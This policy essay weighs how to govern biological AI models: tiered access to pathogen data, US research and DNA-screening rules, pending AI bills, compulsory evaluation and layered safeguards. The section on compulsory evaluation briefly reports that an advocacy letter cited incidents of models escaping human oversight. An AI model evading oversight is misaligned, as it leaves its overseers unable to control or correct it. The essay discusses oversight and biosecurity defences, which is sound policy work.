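Funders and journals depend on developers to describe their models honestly, but whoever controls the training data depends on this less. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five biosecurity data levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. Some of the same people had proposed the 2024 law on evaluating models before release.

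| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals change hosts, persist in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
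| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, on a secure system |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people than natural strains | Screening before access, on a secure system |

At the upper levels, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only results that the host had checked. Health researchers already work this way, for example when they use OpenSAFELY to analyse patient records in England, but such systems have not had to support very large AI training runs. The host could refuse to let anyone export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, or allow export only after specified safety evaluations. The second rule would be much firmer than a promise to run the evaluations, because a developer who skipped them would not get the model.

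Data controls could also make some open releases safer. If people can't obtain the data needed to retrain a model for a dangerous purpose, its developer has less reason to withhold the weights.

However, the proposal covers only newly created data, and much viral sequence data is already public. It also assumes that dangerous abilities depend on laboratory measurements of what mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve less.

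They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it. These two guarantees respond to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide and their decisions are hard to challenge. The board would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

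More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, but the levels remain a proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH or its equivalents abroad could write the first version if Congress is slow. That would leave out privately funded work but at least cover new publicly funded data.

### Governments

A government can demand information that developers would not volunteer, and it can punish people who ignore its rules. So far, US rules have mostly covered laboratories and DNA suppliers. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* noted that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. Congress also has not given any agency broad powers over AI.

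A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy on dual-use research. The replacement, issued in July 2026, does not prohibit most purely computational work. Rivera had recommended a rule for models that would narrowly define computational pathogen research and require review before both funding and deployment, but the new policy does not include one.

The July policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to set up annual training on dangerous gain-of-function research by mid-January 2027. The U.S. Government counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so academics who build biological AI models may have to attend. The required training covers dangerous experiments, so institutions that want to cover models and weights would have to add their own material.

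The policy is also an example of enforcement. Each year a federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose lead scientists attested that they involved no dangerous research. A scientist or institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for a false attestation. The protein designers' pledge has no comparable audits or penalties.

For AI models themselves, the federal government has relied on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In September, Bettelheim and Owens reported growing calls for government review and safety standards to replace voluntary consultations between AI companies and officials.

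Three proposals in Congress could make the norms hold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the present system, though called voluntary, may be less so in practice.

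| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach biological AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 research policy | Issued, with institutions' duties due by mid-January 2027 | Mainly when a project also plans to make or alter a dangerous agent |
| November 2026 DNA screening policy | Issued, with full force in October 2027 | No, it covers DNA suppliers and federally funded buyers |
| Voluntary federal testing | In use | It is meant for the most advanced general-purpose models |
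| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July and since revised | Its sponsors wanted to cover only the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Only if its definition of advanced AI includes specialised models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only if its definition of advanced AI includes specialised models |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors as saying that it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. That would exclude a university laboratory with a small, worrying virus model. If Congress has not passed the bill by early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

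### Should evaluation be compulsory?

The best argument for a law is that it could cover everyone in the country. A start-up with private investors and no wish to publish in a journal can ignore most of the pressures described above. A law would also protect careful groups from careless domestic rivals, because both would have to wait.

In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI and other organisations told Senate leaders that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and called for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter's examples, which include incidents of models escaping human oversight, come from large general-purpose systems. These examples support the letter's case against trusting the biggest AI companies, but they are weak evidence about university protein designers.

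A compulsory test would be expensive if it covered too many models. A team that needs about three weeks per model, roughly what SecureBio took for GPT-6.2 Astra, could test 17 a year. Two such teams would be enough for a law that covered 20 new biological models a year, but if it covered 600, the country would need about 35 teams, and most of them would spend their time on harmless tools.

Lawmakers would therefore need a narrow definition, which is hard to write. The July policy drew complaints even though governments have spent decades defining dangerous experiments. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), some scientists who support tighter regulation feared that vague wording would make the rules less clear. ASM, a society of microbiologists, objected that broad categories could stop work the country needs to fight outbreaks, as CIDRAP's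 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. Lawmakers writing equivalent definitions for AI models would have much less experience to draw on.

Bloomfield and colleagues would avoid some of this by naming particular virus families, types of data and quantities. A list is easier to apply than a judgement about what scientists can "reasonably" anticipate, though somebody must keep it up to date.

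The speed of review also matters. The federal body that will review risky experiments should finish each case within 90 days where practicable. Baidu released its rival to AlphaFold 3 about 90 days after the original, so an American group could lose its lead over foreign competitors during a model review of that length.

Some developers might also move abroad or lose out to groups already there. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern. A US law could not stop a foreign group from posting model weights online, where Americans could download them. The problem is milder for physical goods such as synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US market-access rules may lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening, but the developer of a free model has no American sales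 to lose.

These objections are serious against a duty to test every biological model, but much weaker against a narrow one. Few university groups would leave the country to avoid a three-week test, especially if someone else paid for it. A law could start with models trained on data at levels 3 and 4, and grant conditions could cover less worrying projects.

The government could also offer tests before requiring them. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. Academic groups would get help they can't now afford, and officials would learn which models are worth testing before defining in law which ones must be tested.

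### The case for DNA screening instead

Many protein designers would put the effort into screening by DNA suppliers. A supplier sees which sequence is being ordered and who is ordering it, and can refuse the order. This check works even if the design came from a foreign model or one that a developer released without testing. Unlike withholding a model, it stays useful after somebody else publishes an equivalent.

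Screening is also closer to becoming a legal requirement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the origins of screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups acted first, and by the mid-2000s had written screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy with penalties.

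NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violations can lead to an immediate loss of federal funding and a ban of up to five years.

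The policy still does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and responsible companies have to compete with those that skip it. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one that covers every supplier.

Such a law has unusually broad support. DNA manufacturers themselves signed the June 2026 open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins finds support in both parties and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. No comparable coalition of biological AI developers is asking for compulsory evaluation.

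These are good reasons to pass a screening law first, but they do not remove the need to test models. Rivera describes DNA synthesis as one of the last checkpoints before someone could build a hazard, and recommends using other safeguards earlier. If a supplier misses a dangerous order, little remains to stop the buyer except the difficulty of the laboratory work.

Gene synthesis suppliers will miss some dangerous orders. Microsoft's researchers found that the screening software of the time could overlook AI-designed variants of worrying proteins. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that after companies improved the software, it missed only about 3 percent of the problematic variants. CSIS warns, however, that screening based on fixed lists could quickly fall behind.

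Even meeting the field's own goals would leave gaps in screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80 percent of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to companies that screen, about 72 percent of all companies would both check an order and recognise the danger, and more than a quarter could let a dangerous order through. Monrad and colleagues also want to prevent people from finding out which companies might do so, which would be a sensible precaution with a gap that large.

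### Several checks at once

In an August 2026 report on AI-enabled biological weapons, RAND argued that no single check is enough. It proposed nine measures with four broad aims, which Owens (2026) summarises in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* as managing access to sensitive information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. Withholding a dangerous model serves the first aim and DNA screening the second. RAND counts public-health preparedness as deterrence, because an attacker has less to gain if a country can contain an outbreak quickly.

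RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons. This is a reason to start with academic funders, who have the most influence over the groups that publish most freely, but it also means that much of the burden would fall on open science. Guerra proposed producing more biological data for curing diseases while limiting the most sensitive datasets to legitimate scientists.

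The checks can also strengthen each other. Under the November policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems and maintain the list of worrying sequences. NTI wants Congress to make sure those tests include AI-designed sequences. NIST will need to know what new models can design, and developers' evaluations could supply that information.
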